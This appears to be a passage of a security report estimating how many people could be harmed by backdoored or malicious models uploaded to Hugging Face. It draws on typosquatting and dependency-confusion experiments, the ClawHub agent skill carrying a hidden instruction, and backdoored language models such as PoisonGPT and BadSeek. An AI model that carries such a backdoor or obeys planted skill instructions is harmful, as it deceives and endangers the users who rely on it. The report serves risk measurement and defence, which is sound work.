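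Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that 2,400 people downloaded the data, although the author describes them that way. Under the five-minute rule, one person who loaded the dataset on twenty different days would count twenty times. The author attributes the January peak to projects starting in the new year, but did not track who downloaded the dataset.

The author still does not know whether anyone trained a model on the data. The planted marker, a particular GitHub username, was unlikely to reveal this, because someone would have to see the name in a model's output and recognise it. A company that trained a model for internal use would probably never show its output to the author, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that nobody used the data.

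### What no known victims can prove

People sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from a download count, arguing that if many people downloaded a bad model and nobody reported harm, the risk must be small. A standard test of this argument assumes that each of n downloaders independently has the same probability p of becoming a victim, so the chance of no victims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no victims at least one time in twenty is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

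PoisonGPT had about 40 downloads and no known victims. If none of 40 downloaders was a victim, the 95% upper confidence limit on the victim rate is about 3/40, or 7.5% (7.2% by exact calculation). This is weak reassurance, because a model with 10,000 similar downloaders could still have several hundred victims. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 downloaders with no victims.

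The calculation also works only if researchers would have learned of any victims, and if the downloaders resembled ordinary adopters. Neither was true of PoisonGPT. A school whose chatbot gave a wrong answer about the moon would have had no reason to contact Mithril Security. Huynh thought that the downloaders knew about the backdoor, and downloads by people studying a model don't show how often others would be deceived by it.

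The limit rises quickly when these conditions fail. The table shows the highest victim rate consistent with no known victims, by number of unwitting downloaders, at the same one-in-twenty standard.

| Unwitting downloaders | If every victim became known | If one victim in ten became known |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 72% |
| 10 | 26% | No limit |
| 2 | 78% | No limit |

"No limit" means that even if every unwitting downloader had been a victim, the researchers would quite likely have heard nothing. If Huynh was right that almost none of the downloaders were unwitting, PoisonGPT belongs at the bottom of the table or below it.

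The rule of three can mislead badly, as the privacy-filter figures show. HiddenLayer identified no victims, so dividing 3 by the 244,000 downloads would suggest that fewer than one downloader in 80,000 became a victim. CipherWatch counted all 244,000 as victims. Both calculations use a download count that the attackers probably manufactured, and nobody was in a position to observe the victims.

Researchers can sometimes check whether a malicious model had victims. In November 2026, JFrog found malicious models that sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog could inspect the repository and found data from the attacker's own test but none from a real victim. This is much better evidence that the models had no victims than an absence of complaints. But Hugging Face disabled the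 models on the day they appeared, and researchers can't calculate a victim rate without a reliable number of downloaders.

### A harmless control

Researchers could learn more by also uploading harmless models. People choose a model before its trigger can occur, so researchers can measure c, the share who choose it, just as well with an unaltered copy as with a backdoored one. An unaltered copy can also stay online for months without endangering anyone, whereas Fogel and colleagues had to remove their altered files.

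The comparison needs two kinds of harmless copy. One would have whatever the attacker relies on to attract users, such as a familiar name or a polished description. The other, the control, would be the same model uploaded on the same day from an equally obscure account, but without that feature. Bots, mirrors and scanners should reach both, so the control would show roughly how many downloads a model receives when hardly anyone has chosen it. Researchers would have to keep the experiment secret until it ended, because publicity would attract curious people.

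Suppose the attractive copy drew 40 downloads and the control 35. Only the difference of 5 could be due to the attraction, and even that could easily be chance, because the typical random error in the difference would be about 9 if downloads arrived independently. With twenty copies of each kind and the same average downloads per copy, the difference would be 100 and the typical error about 39, which would be reasonable evidence of a real effect. Automated downloads often come in bursts, so a real trial would probably need more than twenty copies of each kind.

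None of the five demonstrations compared earlier reports a control of this kind. Running one with a misspelled company name would conflict with Hugging Face's rule against deceptive content, so researchers would need the site's permission. The site could also help with the counting, because its request logs can distinguish a thousand visitors from one machine that checks for updates a thousand times. The logs would not show r, the share of choosers who use the model for real work. Repeated requests from one address over several months might come from a business that depends on the model or from a forgotten automated test.

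## Where do people and companies get their models?

One objection to all the demonstrations is that nobody would do real work with a model from an account they had never heard of. This is mostly right for full-size models from famous developers, but much weaker for compressed and modified copies, because people who use those already depend on third parties. If it were true of every model, c, the share of viewers who choose the model in the formula for expected victims, would be close to zero for any new account.

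### What users look for

The main evidence that users prefer established developers is a small, fairly old set of interviews. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 engineers and data scientists about how they choose models on Hugging Face. Most took an existing model and trained it further for their own task. They commonly chose models from large technology companies such as Google and Meta, because they thought these companies cleaned their training data carefully and the models were easy to adapt.

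These reasons concern quality rather than safety. Only three of the 12 mentioned security or privacy as a problem, while ten complained about missing information and nine about models that didn't perform as their makers claimed. Preferring large companies still protects people who check which account they are downloading from, but it does little for someone who wants Google's model and downloads an identical-looking copy from elsewhere.

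Almost all the interviewees also considered popularity important. One said that a model with lots of downloads could be a good starting point, and another said that popular models are usually maintained. Attackers can fake popularity, as they probably did with the copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 earlier studies in *What do we know about Hugging Face?* They found that one common claim, that popularity affects people's choices more than maintenance or quality, rested only on 12 interviews from one earlier paper. They tested the claim in two ways, and neither test strongly supported it. Several researchers worked on both papers.

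One study tested whether users favour models that are already popular, in which case the most popular models should stay the same. It compared the 1,000 most downloaded models on four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed each time, and 2,535 different models appeared on it in all. The equivalent list for NPM, the main public site for JavaScript software, included only 1,127 different packages.

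They then counted how many new models other people had built from each of the 15,000 most popular ones. Models with more downloads tended to have more derived models, but the correlation was weak. By their fitted line, a model with ten times the downloads had about 1.4 times as many derived models.

The rapid turnover shows that users are willing to switch to new models, as an attacker would need them to be. But a new release from Meta's long-established account counts as a newcomer just as a stranger's first upload does, and Jones and colleagues did not determine which kind of publisher the newcomers came from.

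*Learning From the Best* compares the most popular 10% of 66,909 models, collected in February 2026, with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer descriptions, with a median of 451 words against 234 when popularity was measured by downloads. They also had more code examples and more links to papers and program code. Given one random model from each group, a statistical model using 26 features of this kind ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time.

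An attacker can copy a long description in a minute, and the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter copied one. The analysis doesn't show that copying one brings users, because it does not control for the publisher's reputation, and famous developers write long descriptions but would attract users anyway. It also leaves out models less than about six months old and those with fewer than two likes. The likes requirement alone cut the sample from 967,002 models to 66,909, so the results are weak evidence of how many users a stranger's week-old copy would attract.

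The correlation between a model's rank by downloads and its rank by likes was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The difference was clearest for compressed models, which made up 31.1% of the least liked group but only 14.7% of the most liked. The least and most downloaded groups contained almost the same share of them. One explanation in *Learning From the Best* is that people download compressed versions of models they already know, without feeling any need to like them. If so, many of these users have thought carefully about the original model but hardly considered who compressed it.

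### A few publishers get most of the downloads

Download totals seem to support doubts that uploaded backdoors pose much risk. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads, and that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads.

The first of these figures may be a mistake. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 49.6% for a larger group, the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the researchers work at Hugging Face, so the company may have taken the number from their paper and misdescribed the group. If so, about 2,900 models, not 200, account for about half of downloads. That is still only about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the site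 at the time.

Downloads are also heavily concentrated in other counts. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads. In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face attributes 80% of all downloads to 50 publishers. In *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a post on its company blog, MoClaw counted only the 1,000 most downloaded models and attributed 46% of their downloads to five organisations.

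These totals are a poor guide to how often people download the kind of model that researchers have backdoored. About 92% of the downloads in Hugging Face's analysis were of models with fewer than a billion parameters, while PoisonGPT and BadSeek each had at least six billion. Many small models sort text and images, or turn them into numbers for a search engine, rather than hold conversations.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists the ten language models with the most downloads on 30 September 2025. All ten came from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba or Google. This is good evidence that the most downloaded language models come from famous developers, but a list of ten can't show whose models people choose further down the ranking.

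The same list shows why it is hard to check an account name. The most downloaded model, OpenAI's GPT-2, was under openai-community, while another OpenAI model was under openai. Meta's models appeared under both facebook and meta-llama, so a user who knew this might well have accepted facebook-llama, the fake account that Protect AI described. A missing verification badge doesn't tell the user much either, because Hugging Face had verified only 199 of 6,243 organisations, or about 3%, when Jiang and colleagues counted.

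Companies' share of downloads has also fallen since those interviews. Among the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, it fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share for models uploaded by individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Automated traffic distorts these figures less than the public counts, because the researchers had Hugging Face's full records and counted each user at most once a day per model. Some individuals have built up a reputation over years, so they are not necessarily strangers. But the figures rule out the strong form of the objection, that people use only models from companies.

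### How careful users come to depend on strangers

A large share of downloads now comes from repackagers, which redistribute models that others developed. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the publisher with the most downloads was a repackager, lmstudio-community, with 16.4%. DeepSeek, the highest-ranked original developer, had 9.6%. Together with two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, lmstudio-community had over 22%, according to Longpre and colleagues. The total share for repackagers must be higher, because this figure covers only three of them.

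lmstudio-community is hardly an unknown account, so its success doesn't show that a new one would do well. It does show that users accept a copy from someone other than the developer. Some of them may never have chosen the account, if the program they use to run models pointed them to it.

GGUF files give users the most choice of publisher. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) examined the 1,000 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and grouped them by original model. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers, and the median number of publishers was three. These 61 models accounted for about three quarters of the downloads, so most people who downloaded a popular GGUF file could choose from several accounts. Lambert and Brand add that such re-uploads are especially common for small, popular models.

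Users can't check one publisher's file by comparing it with another's, because honest publishers' files almost never match. Wang and Buyya found 738 cases in which different publishers offered the same model at the same level of compression, and in 724 of them (98%) the publishers had no identical files. Publishers often use different sample texts to decide which of the model's numbers to store most precisely. Among 23 pairs of files made with different sample texts, the typical pair differed in about a fifth of the bytes that could be compared. A change as small as Tanveer's backdoor, if it survived compression, would be lost among these ordinary differences.

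Users can avoid relying on a redistributor by downloading the developer's full-size weights and compressing them on their own machines. That requires some skill and a computer that can store and process a file several times larger than the one they want. Many people use a redistributor to avoid this work.

People who want an "uncensored" model often can't get one from the original developer. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and an uncensored model is one from which somebody else has removed this training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified 3,471 original models of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models. These counts are approximate because an AI model sorted the repositories into categories.

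At least 1,055 accounts had made the original models with refusals removed, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. A user who picks a model from one of these single-model accounts has almost no track record to judge it by. In late 2025 a new tool reduced removing refusals to a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Far fewer accounts make the compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of them, and mradermacher alone made 2,905, or 36%. mradermacher takes public requests for models to compress, and 10a Labs found about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Only 24% of the people who made uncensored models also redistributed any, so the account that publishes a copy usually had no part in altering the model.

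When an uploader such as mradermacher compresses and republishes a stranger's model, it can reach people who would never download from a stranger. A user who has had good experiences with mradermacher's files may trust the next one, even though someone unknown trained the model. BadSeek reached mradermacher's page this way, though a real attacker would have chosen a name that didn't hint at the backdoor.

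Merged models, which blend the weights of several others, have a similar problem, because their users depend on the person who did the merging and on the creator of every model in the blend. Merged models are a small part of the supply, however. 10a Labs counted only 547 merges of uncensored models, and merged models of all kinds accounted for 1.3% of 2025 downloads in the sample from Longpre and colleagues.

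### When a program or service does the choosing

Many users don't search Hugging Face. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has its own library, where users can download a model with one short command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications used the Dolphin family of models, which 10a Labs attributed mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library.

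Even among unregulated applications built on uncensored models, most of the use goes to a few familiar names. The finding doesn't cover ordinary software, where the percentages may be quite different. A misspelled account on Hugging Face doesn't affect people who use Ollama's library, whose risk depends on what the library contains.

Commercial services run the model for the customer, who never handles the files. Featherless offers BadSeek this way. Its listing, *sshh12/badseek-v2*, gives the model's size, the length of text it can process and whether it can call tools, as a listing for an ordinary model might. The listing also includes a warning with examples, such as a password keeper that will share a password with people from the attacker's domain.

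Featherless does not say on the listing how it selects models, and it may be willing to offer a backdoored one to researchers as long as the warning is there. The listing therefore doesn't show that an unlabelled backdoor would get in automatically, but it does show that customers can't take a model's presence on the service as a sign that it is safe. Google's Vertex AI is a more worrying example, since it offered the model whose abandoned name Saraf and Balassiano registered.

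### Company rules

A company could block many of these routes by letting its staff use models only from approved accounts, but there is little evidence on how many companies do this. The interviewees in Jiang and colleagues described four stages, which were deciding whether an existing model would suit the task, selecting one, testing it and putting it into use. None of these stages involved checking the publisher against a list. However, the interviews covered engineers' choices rather than company policy, and only two of the 12 interviewees worked for large organisations, where formal rules are more likely.

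One interviewee mentioned a different kind of restriction. The team could not run a model on Hugging Face's own service because that would have meant sending it sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, but it pushes companies towards downloading models and running them themselves, so they then have to worry about where the files come from.

A company rule that models must come from Hugging Face would have allowed PoisonGPT, while a list of permitted accounts would have blocked it if software enforced the list and staff did not have to spot the missing "h" in the account name. But if the list included an account that compresses and republishes other people's models on request, it would indirectly admit models from people the company had never heard of.

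### Whom a misspelled name can reach

The table groups users by how they get their models and shows whether a copy uploaded under a misspelled or unfamiliar account could reach each group. It does not show how many users would choose that copy.

| How the user gets the model | Can the copy reach them? |
|---|---|
| Software that already contains the correct address | No |
| A link from the developer's own website | No |
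| An employer's enforced list of accounts | No, unless the list is too broad |
| The library of a program or commercial service | Only if someone adds the copy to the library |
| An address typed by hand | Yes, but only after the right typing error |
| A search on the hub for a famous model | Yes, if the user doesn't check the account |
| A search for a compressed copy | Yes, and an unfamiliar account is normal |
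| A search for an uncensored or merged version | Yes, even without imitating anyone |

PoisonGPT's story of the school fits people who type in a model's address or search for a famous model. The sceptic's objection is strongest in these cases, because the user wants a particular developer's model and the genuine one is available, usually with far more downloads. Someone looking for a compressed copy has no such obvious choice, and if three accounts already offer one, a fourth does not look suspicious.

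Developers can filter Hugging Face's models by task and sort them by downloads, likes, date or current popularity, according to *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025). An attacker's new copy of a model would be near the bottom when sorted by downloads or likes. In data from early 2024, the median model with a description had two downloads in the past month and no likes, and about a third had no downloads at all. An attacker who uploads a copy and waits should therefore expect almost nobody to see it. The fake Privacy Filter overcame this only with a great deal of apparently fake activity.

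### When the official copy is the bad one

Everything so far assumes that the official copy of a model is safe. If that copy contains a backdoor, a user could check every letter of the address, confirm the badge and follow the link from the developer's website, and still download the backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues pointed out that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with general write permission could change any of that organisation's models. An attacker who took over one such member's account could therefore change them all. The badge would not prevent this, because it shows only that the organisation controls a particular web domain.

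Publishers can sign each change with a cryptographic key, which lets others confirm who made it. In August 2022, only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) contained signed changes, and only two verified organisations had any such repository. Signing may have become more common since then.

Users can partly protect themselves by fixing the exact version they download, so that later changes to the repository don't reach them. This helps against an attacker who breaks in after the user has tested the model. It does nothing if the chosen version already contained a backdoor, whether an attacker or the developer planted it.

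The concentration of downloads makes it hard for an unknown account to reach many users, but it would also make a break-in at a popular account much more damaging. An attacker who altered lmstudio-community's files, for example, could reach the users behind about one in six downloads of recently created models.

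## Has anyone measured how often people install something planted?

Researchers have planted harmless software packages and an add-on for an AI agent online and recorded who ran them. No published experiment seems to have done the same with a language model. The package experiments reached thousands of machines, largely because people or programs were already requesting package names that nobody had registered. A stranger who uploads another copy of a popular model does not benefit from such requests.

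### Misspelled packages

Programmers install much of their code as packages, ready-made components from public registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby. To install a package, a programmer types a command with its name, and the registry sends whatever someone has uploaded under that name.

*Typosquatting package managers* (Nikolai Tschacher, 2016) describes an experiment for his bachelor's thesis. Over several months, he uploaded 214 packages to three registries, including PyPI, under names that people might type by mistake. All three registries let a package run code while it installs. Tschacher's code sent a short report to a university server and warned the user about a possible typing error. Copying the files without installing them sent no report, so he could tell installations from downloads. Reports came from 17,289 distinct internet addresses, 15,221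 of which had used PyPI.

The number of machines could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, because a whole office can share one address and a laptop can use several in a month. Reports from at least 43.6% of the addresses showed that the code had run with administrative rights, which would have let a real attacker take over the machine. Tschacher puts this at 8,552 computers, but 43.6% of 17,289 addresses is only about 7,500. He seems to have applied the percentage to 19,603, his larger count of "distinct interactions".

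A few names brought in most of the installations. The average package had 92, with a standard deviation of 433, and urllib2 alone had 3,929 in almost two weeks. That is the correct name of a module that came with Python, so the people who typed it were trying to install something they already had. The least-installed package had one installation, which Tschacher attributes to a mirror or crawler. If every package had one such installation, they would make up only about 1% of the total.

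The experiment counted mistakes but could not give a rate, because Tschacher did not know how many people had typed the right names. The nearest thing to a rate comes from 1,454 machines that also sent a record of past installation commands. On 90 of them (6%) someone had tried to install a package called git, and on 89 someone had tried scikit, although PyPI had neither. These rates are probably too high for programmers in general, since all of these machines had already installed one of Tschacher's packages.

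### Packages that nobody typed

In 2020 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an attacker may not need to rely on typing errors. Large companies write packages for their own use and keep them in private registries. Some of their build systems, the programs that assemble finished software, also looked in the public registries and took whichever copy had the higher version number. Birsan published over 200 packages under names that companies used privately, according to The Stack's *Security researcher hacks Apple, Google, Microsoft, after compromising upstream software packages*. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

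According to The Hacker News (2021), Birsan's packages reported back when they ran, so he had a record of every machine that had installed one. The published total counts companies instead of machines. More than 35 ran his code, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and most had over 1,000 employees. Shopify's build system installed his package within a few hours of the upload.

Bug bounty payments also support Birsan's own log. He earned over $130,000 from these rewards, which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and a company has every reason to check such a claim before it pays. But the press reports don't give the number of companies he tried, so his success rate can't be calculated from the 35 successes.

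Birsan had labeled his packages "for security research only", but the build systems installed them without anyone reading the label. PoisonGPT's page carried a similar notice, but most of its visitors were people who could read it.

He also had permission, either under the companies' bounty rules or through testing agreements arranged in advance, according to Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021). Sonatype, a company that monitors packages, says it spotted his uploads early and contacted him, and he explained what they were for. His packages may therefore have stayed up longer than a criminal's would have. Tschacher had a similar doubt about his own packages, because he could not tell how far the university's name had kept security researchers from stepping in.

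### A name that chatbots invented

Chatbots that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado asked four models 47,803 programming questions. He reports rates of invented packages from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64.5% for Gemini Pro, though all four models are now long out of date.

Language models repeatedly invented a package called huggingface-cli. Bar Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package under that name and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners, and he calls the 30,000 "authentic". His was the only one of the package experiments with a deliberate control, but he did not publish the control's download count, so nobody else can check how many of the 30,000 downloads came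 from scanners.

Reported totals also differ. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) dates the upload to January and repeats the 30,000 figure.

The package was empty, so it couldn't record installations. Most of the downloads probably were installations, because Python's usual command downloads and installs together, although automated jobs may have made many of them. The count also can't show that chatbots caused the downloads. A programmer could easily have guessed the name huggingface-cli, because it belongs to a real tool that people install under a different name.

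Lanyado also found the wrong name in other people's documentation, including the instructions for an Alibaba research repository. Anyone who follows such instructions installs whatever the name's owner has uploaded. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) lists copied tutorials, typing errors and chatbots as sources of wrong names.

### An add-on that people had to choose

In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly ran a test that was more like choosing a model to download. He used ClawHub, a site where users of an AI agent now called OpenClaw share add-ons known as skills. A skill consists mainly of written instructions that teach the agent a task. O'Reilly's skill, "What Would Elon Do?", was presented as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk.

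He told The Stack, in *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot/Moltbot*, that he first used automated requests to raise the skill's download counter to over 4,000. The skill reached the top of the site's download ranking, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment.

Downloading the skill did nothing by itself. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that people saw a harmless message saying they had been hacked only after they installed and used the skill. PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, adds that the agent asked for permission before running the command that contacted O'Reilly's server. The server's log therefore covers people who noticed, chose and ran the skill, set off the hidden instruction and approved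 the command. No other experiment in this report follows strangers through as many of the steps that an attack using a backdoored model needs.

The number of people who ran the skill is less certain. *The #1 Most Downloaded AI Skill Was Malware* (Hacker Noob Tips) and *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor* (Lier) both give 16 developers in eight hours, but both retell O'Reilly's own account. If that figure is right, the ClawHub counter overstated the number of people who ran the skill by a factor of about 250. The 16 don't include anyone who installed the skill without using it or who refused the command. Nobody reported how many people saw the page, so c, the share of viewers who choose an item, remains unknown.

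After the experiment, VPN Central's *OpenClaw Supply Chain Attack* presented the skill as real malware with thousands of downloads, almost all of which O'Reilly had made himself. ClawHub has since added automatic scanning, but Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May 2026 that the site had not blocked.

### Abandoned model names

For language models, the closest result is Saraf and Balassiano's work for Unit 42 on lapsed Hugging Face names. They took over one name that Google's Vertex AI still offered and another in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and gained access to the environment where Azure ran the model. They then searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that refer to models whose owner's name anyone could register.

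This is a count of places where there could be a victim. The code containing a GitHub reference might run a thousand times a day, or it might be an example that nobody has opened for years. Unit 42 reports no outside users who received the altered models. Presumably the researchers started the deployments on Google's and Microsoft's services themselves, and they removed the harmful code once they had shown that it worked. The payload was also code that ran when the model loaded, not a backdoor.

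Some of the thousands of projects are more exposed than others. If a model's owner deleted the account, the project stops working, and someone will probably notice and change the address. If the owner transferred the model first, Hugging Face's forwarding keeps the project working, so nobody has a reason to check the address. Unit 42 found both kinds but does not say how many of each.

### What carries over to models

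A malicious package can cause harm during installation, but a backdoor in a model's weights can cause harm only once someone runs the model on real work. Developers usually try a large model, and often compare several, before relying on one, so someone who downloads the wrong file has several chances to notice the mistake before it matters. Tschacher's 17,289 installations therefore can't be treated as equivalent to 17,289 users of a bad model.

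Typing errors also matter less on Hugging Face, because every address begins with the publisher's name. A misspelling after the slash still leads to the real publisher's namespace, where strangers cannot upload. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, quotes Tschacher's thesis making this point about publishers' names. Lanyado found some evidence of the same protection in Microsoft's .NET. Many of the .NET packages that chatbots invented began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft and Google, so an attacker could not have registered them.

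Once a model's address is inside a program, it works much more like a package name. Naked Security describes facenet, a package for matching faces, which installs seven named packages and many others, several of which install more. Some programs similarly fetch a model the first time they run, without anyone comparing models at that point, and their users may not know which one it is. The address stays in the code until somebody edits it, and unless the programmer has fixed the exact version, the program can download whatever the model's owner uploads next.

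For these programs, Birsan's result is a fairly good guide. An attacker who controlled the address could have victims within hours, some of them at large and careful companies, and a warning on the model's page would make no difference. The same goes for Tschacher's most successful name, urllib2, because people were trying to install it before he uploaded anything.

A new upload from an unknown account is more like O'Reilly's skill, which nobody was looking for. He had to fake thousands of downloads to get it noticed, as the people behind the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter probably did. The package figures would overstate the number of victims of such an upload, probably by a lot. O'Reilly's 16 would be hardly better as a predictor, because choosing a novelty add-on takes less thought than choosing a model, and people who have just installed a fashionable new agent may be unusually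 willing to experiment.

### The experiment nobody has run

Hugging Face could measure part of the risk without planting anything. Its servers already receive every request for an address that nobody owns, whether someone mistyped it, a chatbot invented it or its owner deleted their account. Tschacher suggested that package registries search their logs for failed installations and block the names people request most often. A similar search of Hugging Face's logs would show how many separate users and programs an attacker could reach by registering each name. It would also have to include the requests that Hugging Face forwards from deleted accounts, since these don't fail.

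Measuring how often people choose a stranger's model requires a planted copy, but researchers can't simply repeat Tschacher's design. His packages ran code, so they could report their own installation. A file of weights can't send anything, and an added program file would count only users who allow such files to run. The signal therefore has to come from the software or network around the model.

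Researchers could recruit developers who need a model for their own work and give them a search page that looks and behaves like a hub. The page would list the genuine models and one harmless, unaltered copy from an unfamiliar account. Researchers would randomly vary the copy's place in the list and its apparent popularity. The control group would see the copy near the bottom, with a plain description and few downloads. The logic is the same as for a control upload on the public site, but here the researchers would know exactly how many people saw the copy. Participants would agree to install a small program that logs each time their machine loads the file and nothing about what they type into it.

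A study needs many participants to measure how often people make a rare choice. The table shows what studies of different sizes could find, counting only developers who see the attractive version of the copy. The second column uses the rule of three.

| Developers who see the copy | Highest c consistent with nobody choosing it | Expected choosers if c is 1 in 1,000 | Expected choosers if c is 1 in 100 |
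|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10 | 100 |

A study with 300 developers is affordable and could show whether c is well above 1%, which would be alarming in itself. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 would take closer to 3,000 developers, and probably the help of several large employers.

Getting consent is the hardest part of measuring this, because developers who know that a study concerns fake models will check account names more carefully than usual. Neither Tschacher nor O'Reilly asked for consent from the people they counted. Tschacher's code also collected hardware details and lists of installed software, and one of the first reader comments on Schneier on Security's *Infecting Systems by Typosquatting Programming Language Libraries* (2016) raised the ethics of the experiment.

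Birsan's arrangement avoids the warning effect because the company agrees and its staff don't know, but the staff haven't consented. A better compromise is to ask participants to join a study of how developers choose models, tell them about the planted copy afterwards, and let them withdraw their data. An ethics committee would have to approve the deception, which should be easier to justify than in the earlier experiments because the copy works exactly like the original and anyone who adopts it loses nothing.

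The study would still estimate r poorly, the share of people choosing the model who go on to use it for real work. If ten people chose the copy and one was still running it a month later, the 95% confidence interval for r would extend from under 1% to about 45%. But researchers can measure r separately, without deceiving anyone. Companies that log their downloads could list the models their staff have already fetched from small, unfamiliar accounts and check how many are in use a month later.

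## What have real attackers put on model hubs?

The malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face mostly carried ordinary malware, which runs when somebody loads a file or follows the instructions on the model's page. In November 2026 a researcher found five that worked through the chat template, a method that Pillar Security had demonstrated in July 2025. None of the reports on these attacks describes an attacker who altered a model's weights to change its answers, the kind of attack that PoisonGPT and BadSeek demonstrated.

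### Tests among the attacks

At the end of February 2024, JFrog reported finding roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded, according to l33tdawg's (2024) *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept by researchers or curious users. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports that JFrog judged ten to be truly malicious, so about nine in ten probably had no intended victim.

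Even the figure of ten depends on guesses about the uploaders' motives. The model that worried JFrog most opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. When JFrog ran it in a controlled environment, nothing further happened. The attacker may have noticed the trap or lost interest, or the uploader may have been a researcher who only wanted to see the connection work.

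Zhao and colleagues, who listed the fifteen popular hubs, also spent over three months scanning a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese company Ant Group for malicious code. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, and nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. Their scanner looked for code, so it could not have found a model that merely gave false answers.

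Tests and attacks remained hard to tell apart. heise's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found two models with malicious code that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. One scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle, the format that lets it run code. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. The model that heise describes looked like a trial of a new method rather than a working attack.

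Users also mistake test files for attacks. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a suspicious file on Hugging Face. Its owner replied that it was a 44-byte file, labeled as a test, that showed a bug in llama.cpp's file reader. Lionhearrtt apparently withdrew the complaint.

Hala Ali, a researcher who scans recent uploads, found malicious files in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a fake copy of an Alibaba model that connected to a rented server in Singapore. It appeared on 27 March, and Ali reported it three days later. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) describes a repository called test-lora-weights, whose files read sensitive data and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had already marked it unsafe but still let anyone download it.

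That repository may really be a test, as its name suggests, but a test that collects real passwords harms anyone who loads it by mistake. The uploader's motive matters more for c, the share of viewers who choose the model, because a thief has a reason to attract users and somebody testing a scanner does not. A count of dangerous files that includes both kinds of upload shows how well scanners work, but very little about how many people attackers are trying to reach.

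### Hugging Face as free hosting

Some criminals use Hugging Face to host malware that has nothing to do with models. Cyber Security News, citing research by the security company Acronis, describes a campaign against Vietnamese financial organisations that stored its malware in a Hugging Face dataset repository. Victims opened a malicious shortcut file, which led to a download from the repository, so they never had to visit the site.

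Other attackers use Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 pages there that stole logins and other personal details. The pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal, and 23 of them were more than a year old. Aikido had no visitor data, so it could not tell how many people had entered a password.

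A much larger campaign appeared on 29 and 30 November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog found 175 accounts hosting 3,501 Spaces that advertised tools such as cheats for the online game Roblox. The pages led visitors through GitHub to another site with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that stole passwords. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

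A tally of "malware on Hugging Face" could include all of these cases, although none of the victims wanted a model. The campaigns show that criminals find it worthwhile to steal passwords, which are valuable as soon as the victim runs the program. A false answer from a model or a security hole in somebody's code is valuable only if the attacker later learns about it and finds a way to exploit it.

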